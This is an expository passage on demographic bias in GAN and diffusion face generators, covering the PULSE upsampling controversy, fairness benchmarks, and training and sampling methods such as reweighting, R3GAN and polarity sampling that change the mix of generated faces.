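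Classifiers can even disagree about the direction of a skew. Three audits looked at gender in StyleGAN2 models trained on FFHQ:

| Audit | Gender of generated faces |
|---|---|
| *FairStyle* (2022) | Slightly more women |
| Kotti and colleagues | No clear imbalance |
| Muñoz, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Bias in Face Generation Models* | More men |

The audits used different classifiers, and their samples may have differed in truncation, so we can't tell from the table whether the generators increased or reduced FFHQ's 55.3% female majority. *FairStyle* also found that combinations of attributes can be very uneven even when the individual attributes are not. Gender was split nearly evenly across its 1,000 sampled faces but far from evenly among people with glasses, which an audit of gender alone would miss.

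Other audits compare generated faces with the population. Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025), in *Fairness is in the details*, tested 10,000 faces from the commercial service Generated Photos against an even gender split and worldwide estimates of age and skin type. The company had adjusted its GAN to produce almost equal numbers of white, Black, Asian and Hispanic faces, so the output reflects the company's choices as well as the training data. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) made a similar comparison for eight text-to-image models. In six of them, over 80% of the faces looked 20 to 39 years old. Four models made mostly men, and two made over 80% women. These differences from the population could come from the training pictures, the training process or the way the models draw samples.

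### Do diffusion models preserve the mix better?

Perera and Patel found that diffusion models shifted attribute shares further from the training data than GANs did, even though diffusion models cover more of the variety in their training data than most GANs. They trained a diffusion model on FairFace photographs, and the share showing white people rose from 57.5% in the training data to 66% in the generated images, while the share showing Black people fell from 42.5% to 34%. The share of men rose from 51.4% to 54%. A model trained on FFHQ raised the share of women from 55.3% to 58%. They also report a loss of people over 50, but the age shares they print for the training photographs and the generated images are identical.

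Their comparison with GANs used only the balanced sets. StyleGAN2-ADA kept the racial mix close to even, while the diffusion models heavily overrepresented white faces, especially when trained on 5,000 or 10,000 images. But the diffusion models also generated much worse faces. When trained on 10,000 racially balanced images, they had an FID of 97 for white faces and 89 for Black faces, compared with 18 and 17 for the GAN. The skew may therefore be due more to poor training than to diffusion itself. Perera and Patel suggest another cause of the skew with the smallest sets, which is that the diffusion models copied some training photographs more often than others.

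The direction of the skew also varied. *Gaussian Harmony* (2023) found that a diffusion model trained on balanced FairFace images generated too many men, but the diffusion models Perera and Patel trained on gender-balanced FairFace subsets generated too many women. When trained on the full FairFace set, the model in *Gaussian Harmony* generated too few people over 40, which would count as amplification because the training set already favoured younger faces.

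Zhang and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about GANs using better-trained models. They trained BigGAN and diffusion models of different sizes on the celebrity photographs in CelebA, without labels, and measured how much the share of each attribute changed from the training data to the generated images. BigGAN changed the shares considerably more than the largest diffusion model did, although the two scored about the same on a combined measure of quality, variety and novelty. A smaller diffusion model changed them about as much as BigGAN did, so a model's size may matter as much as whether it is a GAN.

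The measure counts movement in either direction, so it doesn't show whether minority attributes became rarer. It also compares the samples with validation photographs of different celebrities from those in the training set. Some of the movement could come from differences between the two groups, but that would affect both kinds of model, so it doesn't explain why BigGAN did worse.

The diffusion model produced broadly the same shares in three training runs from different random starting points, whereas Kenfack and colleagues' GANs produced more light digits in some runs and more dark ones in others. An error that repeats is easier to measure and correct than one that changes with every run. Quality scores do not reliably reveal either kind. In Zhang and colleagues' CelebA experiment, the quality scores levelled off after about 300,000 training steps while the attribute shares kept fluctuating,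 so the version with the best quality score may not have the most faithful mix.

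## What happens to a real face passed through a GAN?

The faces described so far came from random latent codes, so a skewed generator misrepresented groups rather than any particular person. Other systems start from a photograph, and a skewed generator can change the apparent race or gender of the person in it.

### Sharpening a blurred face

Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020), in *PULSE*, described a program that turns a tiny picture of a face, as small as 16 × 16 pixels, into a sharp one of 1024 × 1024. The tiny picture doesn't contain enough information to recover the original, because many different sharp faces shrink to the same few pixels. A network trained on squared error would return a blurry average of them. PULSE looks for one sharp face that shrinks to the input, using Nvidia's StyleGAN model trained on FFHQ:

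1. The program picks a random latent code, and StyleGAN makes a face from it.
2. The program shrinks this face to the size of the input and measures how much the pixels differ.
3. It adjusts the code to reduce the difference, and repeats the last two steps up to 100 times, which takes about five seconds.

PULSE searches only codes of typical length, because StyleGAN may produce unrealistic faces from much shorter or longer ones. StyleGAN normally gives all 18 of its layers the same code, but Menon and colleagues found this too restrictive to match the inputs, so PULSE lets the codes differ slightly between layers.

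Forty people rated enlarged faces for quality from 1 to 5. PULSE averaged 3.60, compared with 2.92 for the best earlier method and 3.74 for real photographs. These ratings don't measure whether the face resembles the person in the original photograph. Menon and colleagues also ran these tests on CelebA-HQ, in which almost 90% of the faces are white.

### The photograph of Barack Obama

In June 2020, people began trying PULSE through Face Depixelizer, an online tool by the programmer Denis Malimonov, according to Vice's *This Image of a White Barack Obama Is AI's Racial Bias Problem*. Given a pixelated but recognisable picture of Barack Obama, it returned a white man. Pictures of the actress Lucy Liu and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez also produced white faces. Robert Ness, a machine-learning engineer, ran the code on his own computer and got white-looking faces from pictures of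 Ocasio-Cortez and himself.

Menon and colleagues acknowledged that PULSE produced white faces much more often than others. They wrote that it had probably inherited this bias from StyleGAN's training data, though other factors could contribute. They then added a section on bias to their paper, in which they tested several explanations. Searching among longer or shorter codes made no apparent difference, and neither did starting the search from many random points.

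PULSE was also tested on 100 FairFace photographs per group, with five attempts per photograph, to see whether matches were harder to find for some groups. It found a match in 79.2% of attempts for Black faces, 83.4% for white faces and 90.2% for Latino faces, the highest rate of any group. These differences are too small to explain the results. But the test counted any match as a success, even if it showed someone of another race. The first public version of the code returned its last attempt when it found no match, so some of the widely shared pictures may not have matched their inputs.

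The remaining possible source of the bias was StyleGAN itself. Menon and colleagues cited an audit in which 72.6% of StyleGAN's faces were white and 10.1% were Black. In *Once again, racial biases show up in AI image databases* (2020), Menon, who is Indian, told The Register that PULSE often made him look white too. The team had missed the problem because they tested a skewed model on a similarly skewed set of photographs.

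Researchers disagreed about the cause. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that machine-learning systems are biased when their data are biased, and that the same system trained on faces from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, a researcher on algorithmic bias, objected that the harms of machine learning can't be reduced to biased datasets. LeCun replied that he meant only this case, in which "the bias clearly comes from the data", according to Andrey Kurenkov's *Lessons from the PULSE Model and Discussion* (The Gradient, 2020).

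The artist Mario Klingemann blamed the search. In The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020), he reported getting more non-white faces from the same pixelated picture and the same StyleGAN model by starting from different random codes. This seems to contradict Menon and colleagues' test of random starts, but Klingemann used a different search method, and neither gave counts of the faces they obtained.

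### The most probable face

A short calculation shows how the method can make a skew worse. Workers judged about 69% of FFHQ faces to be white and 4% to be Black. Leave aside the rest, and suppose that a blurred picture fits Black faces five times better than white ones. Bayes' rule weights each group's share by how well the picture fits it:

chance that the face is Black = (0.04 × 5) / (0.04 × 5 + 0.69 × 1) = 0.20 / 0.89 ≈ 22%

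The chance that it is white is 78%. A program that always returns the most probable answer therefore returns a white face every time it receives such a picture. The picture would have to fit Black faces more than 17 times better before the answer changed. A program that draws at random from the matching faces, in proportion to their probability, returns a Black face 22% of the time. (The single likeliest picture need not belong to the likelier group, but it will if the faces in both groups are equally varied.)

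To see the effect on a whole population, suppose that every blurred picture is either dark or light, and that 80% of Black people's pictures are dark but only 16% of white people's. A Black person's picture is then five times as likely to be dark as a white person's, the same ratio as before. Among 1,000 people in the FFHQ proportions, 55 are Black and 945 are white.

| What the program returns | Black people shown as Black | White people shown as white | Black faces among the 1,000 results |
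|---|---|---|---|
| The most probable group | 0 of 55 | 945 of 945 | 0 |
| A random draw | 10 of 55 | 900 of 945 | 55 |
| A random draw that assumes equal groups | 39 of 55 | 666 of 945 | about 320 |

Always choosing the most probable group removes all Black faces, while random draws keep their share at 5.5%. But random draws still give 45 of the 55 Black people a white face and 45 white people a Black face. These errors are equal in number but affect a far larger fraction of the Black people.

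Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues proved in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (2021) that this balance holds for random draws in general, no matter how one divides people into groups. They also proved that if one group is a majority and blurring can hide who belongs to it, no method can both preserve every group's share and give every group the same success rate. The method in the last row of the table succeeds about 71% of the time for each group, but it produces nearly six times as many Black faces as there are Black people.

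### Separating the data from the method

Jalal and colleagues used pictures of animals to test the effect of the search method. They trained StyleGAN2 on 20% cats and 80% dogs, then shrank photographs of 125 cats and 500 dogs. They reconstructed the photographs with PULSE and with a random-draw method, using the same generator for both. The table shows how many animals came out as the wrong species.

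| Size of the shrunken picture | PULSE: cats wrong | PULSE: dogs wrong | Random draws: cats wrong | Random draws: dogs wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 113 | 58 | 102 | 106 |
| 2 × 2 | 104 | 44 | 97 | 81 |
| 4 × 4 | 110 | 25 | 94 | 110 |
| 8 × 8 | 101 | 10 | 70 | 59 |

At 8 × 8 pixels, cats made up 20% of the photographs, 18% of the random draws and 5% of PULSE's results. When Jalal and colleagues trained the generator on 80% cats instead, PULSE turned at least 123 of 125 dogs into cats at every size, and at most one of 500 cats into a dog. LeCun was therefore right that the training data determine which group the errors favour. Klingemann was right that the search method also matters, because with the same generator and data, PULSE exaggerated the skew while random draws roughly reproduced it.

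PULSE usually starts its search from a code that produces the majority animal, and it can stop there if that animal matches the input. This may be why its results come close to those of a search for the most probable answer, although PULSE does not calculate which answer is most probable. At the smallest sizes, it made more errors on dogs than such a search would.

The evidence from faces is less direct. Jalal and colleagues' random draws gave a better likeness of Obama than PULSE did, but they came from a generative model that was not a GAN. The paper doesn't count errors by race for FFHQ. It does sort reconstructions by age and glasses, and the errors were again balanced, with ten adults losing their glasses and eight gaining a pair.

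### A benchmark of five methods

In *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods* (2024), Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues compared five methods of enlarging low-resolution photographs of faces. They trained each method once on FairFace, whose 87,000 training photographs are divided fairly evenly among seven perceived races, and once on UnfairFace, a subset of about 20,000 that is 82% white and 6% Black. They shrank 1,400 test photographs, 200 of each race, to 16 × 16 pixels and used each method to enlarge them to 128 × 128.

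Three of the methods, PULSE, pSp and Fair-pSp, use StyleGAN2. PULSE searches for a code, while pSp trains a network to map the blurred picture directly to one. Fair-pSp adds race labels to pSp and balances the groups during training. The other two methods are Jalal and colleagues' random draws and DDRM, a diffusion method.

The table shows how often a classifier labeled the sharpened face as a different race from the original. It also shows the largest gap between any race's share of the results and the even share of 14.3%.

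| Method | Race changed, UnfairFace | Race changed, FairFace | Largest gap, UnfairFace | Largest gap, FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 65% | 59% | 29 points | 11 points |
| pSp | 56% | 37% | 24 points | 10 points |
| Fair-pSp | 46% | 30% | 24 points | 6 points |
| Random draws | 33% | 31% | 10 points | 8 points |
| DDRM | 68% | 36% | 41 points | 6 points |

Balanced training data reduced the skew for every method, most of all for DDRM, which went from the worst to one of the best. Random draws depended least on the training data, probably because a 16 × 16 pixel image still shows a good deal about skin colour, but the faces were often blurry. DDRM's results with UnfairFace show that the problem is not confined to GANs.

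Some of the apparent changes of race are classifier errors. The classifier is right for only about 71% of FairFace photographs. Laszkiewicz and colleagues kept only test photographs that the classifier labelled correctly, but it could still mislabel the sharpened versions.

They also tested inputs with almost no information about race by averaging the test photographs of each race, shrinking each average to 4 × 4 pixels and generating 100 faces from each. For methods trained on UnfairFace, white faces made up about 97% of PULSE's results, 94% of DDRM's and 71% of the random draws. Since 82% of the training photographs show white people, PULSE and DDRM exaggerated the skew, but the random draws did not.

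Even after training on FairFace, a racially balanced dataset, PULSE produced no white faces from these inputs, and nearly all its faces were Southeast Asian or Latino. The other two methods came close to an even split but produced too few Black faces.

Laszkiewicz and colleagues conclude that no method was fair, because statistical tests rejected an even split in every case. An even split is a demanding standard for a method trained on UnfairFace, since perfect random draws from an 82% white distribution would also fail it. With 1,400 faces, the tests can also detect fairly small departures from an even split, so a method can fail them without being badly skewed.

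### Turning celebrities into engineers

Jain and colleagues, whose GANs generated too few women and non-white professors, also trained CycleGAN, a system that alters existing photographs. It learns to convert pictures from one set into the style of another without matched pairs. A discriminator compares the converted pictures with real ones from the second set, and another loss penalises the system if converting a picture to the other style and back doesn't return the original. The researchers used 16,500 celebrity photographs as the first set and their photographs of engineering professors as the second.

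Jain and colleagues then converted celebrity photographs held back from training, 100 in each of four categories (white, non-white, male and female). The system added glasses and smiles, but it also lightened the skin of non-white celebrities and made women's faces more masculine. They show examples but did not count how often this happened.

CycleGAN's objective would encourage these changes even if training worked perfectly. Roughly 60% of the celebrity photographs show women, while workers judged only 20% of the professors to have mostly feminine features. To match the professors' gender mix, the system would have to make about two thirds of the women look like men. The loss for converting back and forth discourages large changes but doesn't remove this incentive. The experiment therefore shows that the system carried over the imbalance in its target photographs, but it can't show whether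 the system amplified it.

Jain and colleagues also tried "My Twin", a face filter in the photo-sharing app Snapchat, on pictures of six women of colour and six white women. They averaged the colour of a patch of skin across the nose and cheeks before and after applying the filter, and matched each average to the nearest shade on a cosmetics company's chart. The filter lightened five of the six women of colour by one shade and left the sixth unchanged. Among the white women, it lightened two, darkened two and left two unchanged.

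If the filter treated both groups alike, a difference at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about one time in eight. Jain and colleagues describe the case study as initial support and say that stronger claims need more rigorous work. They only presume that the filter uses a GAN, and a filter designed to brighten skin could give the same result. Maluleke and colleagues nevertheless cite the paper as showing that the filter lightens the skin of people of colour.

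## What reduces collapse, and does it correct the mix of attributes?

Changes to training can recover variety that a GAN would otherwise lose, but at best they make the mix of attributes in its samples match the mix in the training photographs. A perfect generator trained on FFHQ would still produce about 4% Black faces. Raising that share takes a separate step, such as weighting some photographs more heavily, letting users request an attribute, or sampling latent codes unevenly.

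### Which mix to aim for

Studies that report less "bias" in generated faces may use the training mix, the population's mix or an even mix as their target. Suppose again that a group makes up 4% of the photographs and 15% of the population. A generator that gives the group 4% of its samples matches the training mix, but is 11 percentage points below the group's share of the population and 46 below an even split between the group and everyone else.

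Maluleke and colleagues compared samples with the training mix, Lafargue and colleagues with estimates for the world's population, and Kenfack and colleagues with an even mix. A population target depends on which population is chosen, and an even mix depends on the list of categories. White faces would make up 14% of an even mix of FairFace's seven perceived races, but 25% of an even mix of four.

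### Showing the discriminator several images

Minibatch discrimination, which uses the minibatch features described earlier, helps the discriminator spot near-copies. StyleGAN uses a simpler version that measures how much the discriminator's internal features vary across a batch and gives the discriminator the average as an extra input. When the generator repeats itself, this average is lower than it is for real images.

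The simpler version reduces collapse only slightly. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier test on stacked digits, which have 1,000 possible combinations. A small Progressive GAN produced 857 combinations without the extra input and 881 with it.

PacGAN joins several images into one input, and its discriminator classifies the whole pack as real or generated. This makes a missing group easier to detect. If 4% of the photographs show a group that the generator never makes, a pack of four photographs has a 15% chance of containing the group, while a generated pack has none. The table compares the total variation distance, or largest gap in share, for this example and the earlier one, in which a group makes up 50% of the photographs but only 46% of the generated faces.

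| Images in a pack | The 4% group is missing | Half of all faces are slightly too rare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 0.078 | 0.042 |
| 4 | 0.151 | 0.062 |

Packing also helps when the group is present but too rare. If its share falls from 4% to 2%, the gap is 0.02 for single images and 0.073 for packs of four.

### Wasserstein losses and gradient penalties

A Wasserstein GAN replaces the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance that the samples would have to move to match the data. The Wasserstein distance shrinks steadily as the samples approach the data, whereas the Jensen–Shannon divergence stays at its maximum until they overlap. Training can therefore show the generator how to improve even when its images are poor.

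The Wasserstein loss also penalises wrong proportions differently from the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If the 4% group lies a distance d from the other faces, the Wasserstein loss is 0.04d when the group is missing and 0.02d when its share is halved. The Jensen–Shannon divergence falls much more steeply, from 0.014 to less than 0.002. An ideal Wasserstein loss therefore keeps much more of its penalty when a group is present but too rare, though real networks only approximate this loss.

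The approximation requires a discriminator whose scores change slowly as the image changes. WGAN-GP, the usual version, adds a penalty that pushes the slope of the scores towards 1. The R1 penalty instead pushes the slope towards 0 at real photographs, and the R2 penalty does the same at generated images. Huang and colleagues explain that 0 is the better target because a flat discriminator leaves the generator in place once it matches the data, while a slope of 1 pushes it away.

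### Comparing each image with a real one

R3GAN, the model that Huang and colleagues built, combines both penalties with a relativistic loss. The discriminator gives a raw score C to a random photograph x and to a random generated image G(z). It then estimates the probability that the photograph is the more realistic of the two, as *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) explains:

1 / (1 + exp(C(G(z)) − C(x)))

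If the discriminator scores photographs and samples separately, a single cutoff may divide them. The generator can then succeed by moving all its samples just past the cutoff, even if they all show one kind of face. The relativistic loss compares the scores of samples with those of photographs, so it still penalizes the generator when photographs of the kinds of face it omits score higher. Sun and colleagues proved that this loss has none of the local minima in which an ordinary GAN can get stuck on a few modes. It was also the loss that kept the rarer digit in their uneven set of 5s and 7s.

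Training can fail to reach the solution even when there are no traps. Huang and colleagues proved that the relativistic loss sometimes fails to converge without a penalty. They also proved that with R1 or R2 it converges if training starts close enough to the solution, but real training starts far away. In tests with small networks on the stacked digits, training with R1 alone diverged under both the ordinary and the relativistic loss. With R1 and R2 together, the generator produced 693 of the 1,000 digit combinations under the ordinary loss and all 1,000 under the relativistic loss.

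Their full model also produced every combination. The table also gives the KL divergence between the mix of combinations in the samples and the even mix in this training set. The last column uses 1,000 × e^(−KL) to convert that divergence into the number of equally common combinations that would give the same divergence.

| Generator | Combinations produced | KL divergence | Equivalent number of equally common combinations |
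|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | 99 | 3.40 | 33 |
| WGAN-GP | 959 | 0.73 | 482 |
| StyleGAN2 | 940 | 0.42 | 657 |
| PacGAN | 992 | 0.28 | 756 |
| Dieng and colleagues' GAN | 1,000 | 0.12 | 887 |
| R3GAN | 1,000 | 0.029 | 971 |

WGAN-GP produced more combinations than StyleGAN2 but in less accurate proportions, so covering more modes doesn't guarantee getting their shares right. R3GAN did both about as well as the test can measure, since with 25,000 samples even a perfect generator would score about 0.02 by chance. The generators differ in size and design, so the table compares whole systems. Each combination makes up 0.1% of the data, so the results show that a GAN can learn very small modes. But because all the combinations are equally common, the test can't show whether a minority survives beside a large majority.

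On FFHQ at 256 × 256 pixels, R3GAN's faces were more varied than StyleGAN2's (recall of 0.49 against 0.43) and of better quality (FID of 2.75 against 3.78). Most of the gain in quality came from a more modern network. In shorter training runs, a StyleGAN2 stripped of its special features had an FID of 12.46, which the new loss lowered to 11.65 and the new network then lowered to 7.05. Huang and colleagues did not measure attribute shares in the faces.

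### Keeping codes distinguishable

The relativistic loss does not stop samples from bunching inside a mode. When Lin and colleagues tried it on their small artificial datasets, many latent codes still gave nearly the same output. Their remedy, pairing regularization, adds a task in which a network identifies which latent code produced each image. On a grid of 25 clusters, pairing helped, but the samples were still far from evenly spread. Coverage was 0.22 for a plain GAN, 0.31 with R1 and 0.43 with R1 and pairing, while recall was above 0.9 for all three.

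Pairing did not reduce quality at the recommended strength. On CIFAR-10 without augmentation, it improved StyleGAN2's FID from 9.22 to 8.60 and left precision almost unchanged. Doubling the strength raised coverage only from 0.731 to 0.736 and lowered precision from 0.677 to 0.650. With augmentation, which most StyleGAN2 users would turn on for a small dataset, the FID improved only from 3.19 to 3.12.

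Mode-seeking regularization rewards variety more directly, by encouraging the generator to make very different images from different codes, but it did worse. In the test without augmentation, it lowered recall from 0.43 to 0.28 and coverage from 0.64 to 0.46, and raised the FID to 16.5. A generator can satisfy this objective by making a few kinds of image that are very different from each other, without covering the range between them.

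### Matching every training image

Another approach, implicit maximum likelihood estimation (IMLE), trains the generator without a discriminator. It generates a large pool of images, finds the one nearest to each training image, and adjusts the generator to bring the two closer. Yu and colleagues added the same kind of objective to StyleGAN2 when they improved its coverage of bald faces.

*One Pass Is Not Enough* combines IMLE with its repeated mapping network. On CIFAR-10, the recall was 0.773, compared with 0.467 for StyleGAN-XL, but the FID was worse, at 3.97 against 1.86. On celebrity faces, the recall was 0.592, compared with 0.362 for the GAN StyleSwin, and the FID was again worse, at 10.67 against 7.99. The IMLE training objective is nearly the same as what recall measures, so recall probably makes IMLE look better than it is. IMLE also ensures only that some code gives an image near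 each photograph. It doesn't control how often random codes produce each kind of face, so a small group could be present but in the wrong proportion.

### Discriminators in fast diffusion models

Developers still use adversarial training in some diffusion models. Ordinary diffusion models are slow, so developers train faster versions that make a picture in one to four passes. With so few passes, training on squared error tends to blur the pictures, and a discriminator can keep them sharp. Stability AI's SDXL Turbo (2023), which can make a picture in one pass, uses an adversarial loss.

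*One Pass Is Not Enough* reports that one-step versions of diffusion models consistently lose coverage. It cites Yin and colleagues (2024), who saw diversity drop when they compressed a multi-step model into a single step, and Salimans and Ho (2022), who saw it fall as they reduced the number of steps. In the paper's own measurements on CIFAR-10, recall was 0.618 for EDM, a multi-step diffusion model, and 0.560 for a one-step consistency model that learned from a diffusion model. Two newer one-step methods had recalls of 0.586 and 0.593, and the second reached 0.615 with two steps.

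None of those one-step models uses a discriminator, so their lower recall can't be due to adversarial training. Denoising diffusion GAN (DDGAN) does use one, and takes four steps on CIFAR-10. On the stacked digits, it produced all 1,000 combinations in nearly even proportions (a KL divergence of 0.071). On celebrity faces, its recall was only 0.205, compared with 0.495 for the best diffusion model and 0.147 for DDPM, an early diffusion model. DDGAN needed about 9 milliseconds per picture, and the best diffusion model needed 1,713. Because these models differ in many other ways, measuring the discriminator's effect would require training the same fast model with and without the adversarial loss.

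### Giving photographs more weight

To change the mix that a GAN aims for, a developer can multiply each photograph's contribution to the loss by a weight:

weight = target share / share in the training data

Suppose 10,000 photographs include 400 (4%) of a minority group, and the target share is 50%. Each minority photograph gets a weight of 0.50/0.04 = 12.5, and each of the others gets 0.50/0.96 ≈ 0.52. The two groups then each have a total weight of 5,000.

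If minority faces make up 4% of the generator's samples, the best discriminator now scores them at 0.50/(0.50 + 0.04), about 0.93, and other faces at 0.50/(0.50 + 0.96), about 0.34. The generator raises its scores by making more minority faces until they make up 50% of its samples.

The weights increase the random error in the average, because a few photographs now have a large influence. A standard formula, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, gives the number of equally weighted photographs whose average would have the same amount of random error.

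| Target | Group's share | Weight for the group | Weight for the others | Equivalent number of photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training mix | 4% | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Population's mix | 15% | 3.75 | 0.89 | 7,604 |
| Even mix | 50% | 12.5 | 0.52 | 1,536 |

Weighting cannot add variety that the photographs lack. If only two of the 400 minority photographs show someone with grey hair and glasses, the weights raise the target share of such faces from 0.02% to 0.25%, but the discriminator still has only two examples to learn from. The generator can carry over grey hair and glasses from majority faces, as generators did with new combinations in experiments by Zhao and colleagues, but it has only 400 photographs to learn the minority group's particular features from.

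The formula needs to know who belongs to the group. Choi, Grover and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*, found a way to estimate the weights without labels:

1. Collect a small reference set with the desired mix, in addition to the large skewed set.
2. Train a classifier to tell which of the two sets a photograph came from, showing it equal numbers from each.
3. Give each photograph in the skewed set the weight c/(1 − c), where c is the classifier's probability that it came from the reference set.
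4. Train the GAN on both sets together, with a weight of 1 for the reference photographs.

In the example, a minority face is 12.5 times as common in an even reference set as in the skewed one. The ideal classifier gives it a 0.926 probability of coming from the even set, and 0.926/0.074 is 12.5.

Choi and colleagues tested this on CelebA with BigGAN. They made one training set that was 90% female, for which the ideal weights are 5 for men and 0.56 for women, and reference sets that were half female. They measured bias as the distance between the gender mix of the samples and that of the reference set. Averaged over four sizes of reference set, weighting the photographs reduced this distance by 49.3% compared with giving them all equal weight. When the skewed set was 80% female, the reduction was 23.9%. In one batch of 100 samples, a classifier labelled 52 as women and 48 as men. Training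 on the reference set alone did not produce recognisable faces, so the skewed photographs were still useful.

The corrected generator's images were slightly worse. Choi and colleagues also point out that other features vary less, because the extra faces from the rare group come from a small set of photographs. They computed FID against a balanced set of photographs, but warn that it may still favour an uncorrected model trained on more data, and so hide the benefit of the correction.

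### Requesting an attribute

Asking a class-conditional GAN for equal numbers of each group corrects the mix only if the images match the requested labels. In *Generating and Controlling Diversity in Image Search*, Tanjim, Sinha and colleagues (2022) trained StyleGAN2 on 8,113 stock photographs of people in 14 occupations, labeled by occupation, gender and four categories of perceived race. They requested 100 images of each of the 112 combinations and used classifiers to check the results.

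| Training method | FID | Images matching the requested race | Images matching all three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 14.89 | 34.7% | 20.3% |
| Extra weight for women and for Black and Asian people | 15.59 | 41.6% | 23.6% |
| Repeating photographs from rare classes | 22.75 | 43.8% | 27.2% |
| Repeating photographs, with augmentation | 17.34 | 51.8% | 27.5% |

With labels alone, requesting a race had little effect, since a generator that made only white faces would match the request 25% of the time. Repeating photographs from rare classes helped, but the discriminator was trained on the same few pictures repeatedly. Training began to diverge, and the generator produced near-copies, an early sign of mode collapse. Augmentation removed most of the repetition. When workers compared the variety of images from the last two methods, 85% of their votes went to the one with augmentation.

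Attribute matching improved, but FID worsened from 14.89 to 17.34. Tanjim and colleagues calculated FID on images requested in the training proportions, but measured attribute matching with equal numbers of requests for each combination. FID therefore provides little information about image quality in the rare classes, where problems are most likely.

The hardest requests were for combinations that were rare or missing in the training set, which had no photograph of a Black woman working as a machine operator and only one of an Asian man working as an administrative assistant. All the models made mistakes on both requests, but the best one usually combined the attributes correctly. It could do so only because each attribute appeared separately in the training set.

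### Choosing codes in a finished generator

Someone who can't retrain a generator can still change which of its faces they use. Setting the truncation level to 1 brings back the rare attributes that truncation removed, but somewhat lowers image quality. Users can also label the faces and discard the surplus. If 4% of a generator's faces belong to a minority group, getting an even mix from a batch of 10,000 would mean keeping all 400 minority faces and one in 24 of the others, and discarding 92% of the batch.

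Classifier errors can spoil this correction. The classifier in the earlier example finds 84% of the minority faces and wrongly adds 3% of the others, so if the user relied on it, a mix that appeared even would contain about 27% minority faces.

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2022), in *MaGNET*, devised a method that needs no labels. A generator stretches some regions of its latent space and squeezes others. Where it stretches, neighbouring codes give very different images, so random codes produce each kind of image there only rarely. *MaGNET* reverses this effect:

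1. Draw a large number of random codes, such as 250,000 for StyleGAN2.
2. For each code, calculate the matrix A of rates at which each pixel changes with each number in the code. The amount of stretching is √det(AᵀA).
3. Choose the final codes from this pool, with probabilities proportional to the stretching.

The result is an even spread over all the images the generator can make. This is a fourth target, different from the training mix, the population's mix and an even mix of groups. Suppose a code is a single number between 0 and 1, and the generator turns codes into faces along a line. The majority has 96% of the codes but only half of the line, and the minority has 4% of the codes and the other half. The generator stretches the minority's codes by a factor of 0.50/0.04 = 12.5 and the majority's by 0.50/0.96 = 0.52. These factors equal the weights in the earlier example, and the minority's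 share rises from 4% to 50%.

If intra-mode collapse has made the minority faces nearly identical, the generator squeezes their codes into, say, 1% of the line. Sampling the line evenly then cuts the group's share from 4% to 1%. The method gives a larger share to groups with more variety in the generator, so a collapsed group becomes even rarer.

Humayun and colleagues report that their method reduced gender bias by 41.2% in a StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ, while improving precision by 4.1% and recall by 3.0%. FFHQ is about 55% female, so if the generator had the same mix, a 41% reduction would lower the share of women by only about two points. They also caution that an even spread of images does not mean an even spread of attributes.

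The effect of *MaGNET* on FID depends on truncation. At psi = 0.7, its code repository lists an FID of 21.34 for ordinary samples and 19.41 for *MaGNET* samples. At psi = 1, the best result came from a mixture with 4.1% *MaGNET* samples, which improved the FID from 2.74 to 2.66. FID compares samples with the training photographs, so any method that deliberately departs from the training mix will worsen FID at some point.

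Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2022), in *Polarity Sampling*, turned the method into an adjustable setting by raising the stretching to a power ρ, the polarity. At ρ = 0 the samples are the generator's usual ones, and ρ = 1 gives the even spread of *MaGNET*. Negative values favour the most common images and larger positive values favour the rarest. In the example with the line, before any collapse, the minority's share changes as follows:

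| Polarity (ρ) | Minority's share |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 0.8% |
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 17% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 96% |

Negative polarity, an alternative to truncation, has a similar effect on rare attributes in this example. In tests on several StyleGAN models, it gave higher recall than truncation at the same precision. For StyleGAN2 on FFHQ, the best polarity setting lowered the FID to 2.57. Positive polarity produces more unusual images but lowers quality, because a generator learns the rarest parts of the data least well.

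Both methods also need a lot of computing before they produce the first image. *Polarity Sampling* calculates the stretching for about 200,000 codes. *Diverse Rare Sample Generation with Pretrained GANs* (2024) notes that producing many rare images requires either preparing such a pool of codes in advance or drawing a very large number of extra samples.

No choice of codes can produce a face the generator never learned to make. *MaGNET*'s guarantee assumes that the generator can produce everything in the real data, and *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) suggests that researchers might use the method to test that assumption. If a generator has completely dropped a group, that group's share is zero at every polarity, and only retraining can bring it back.
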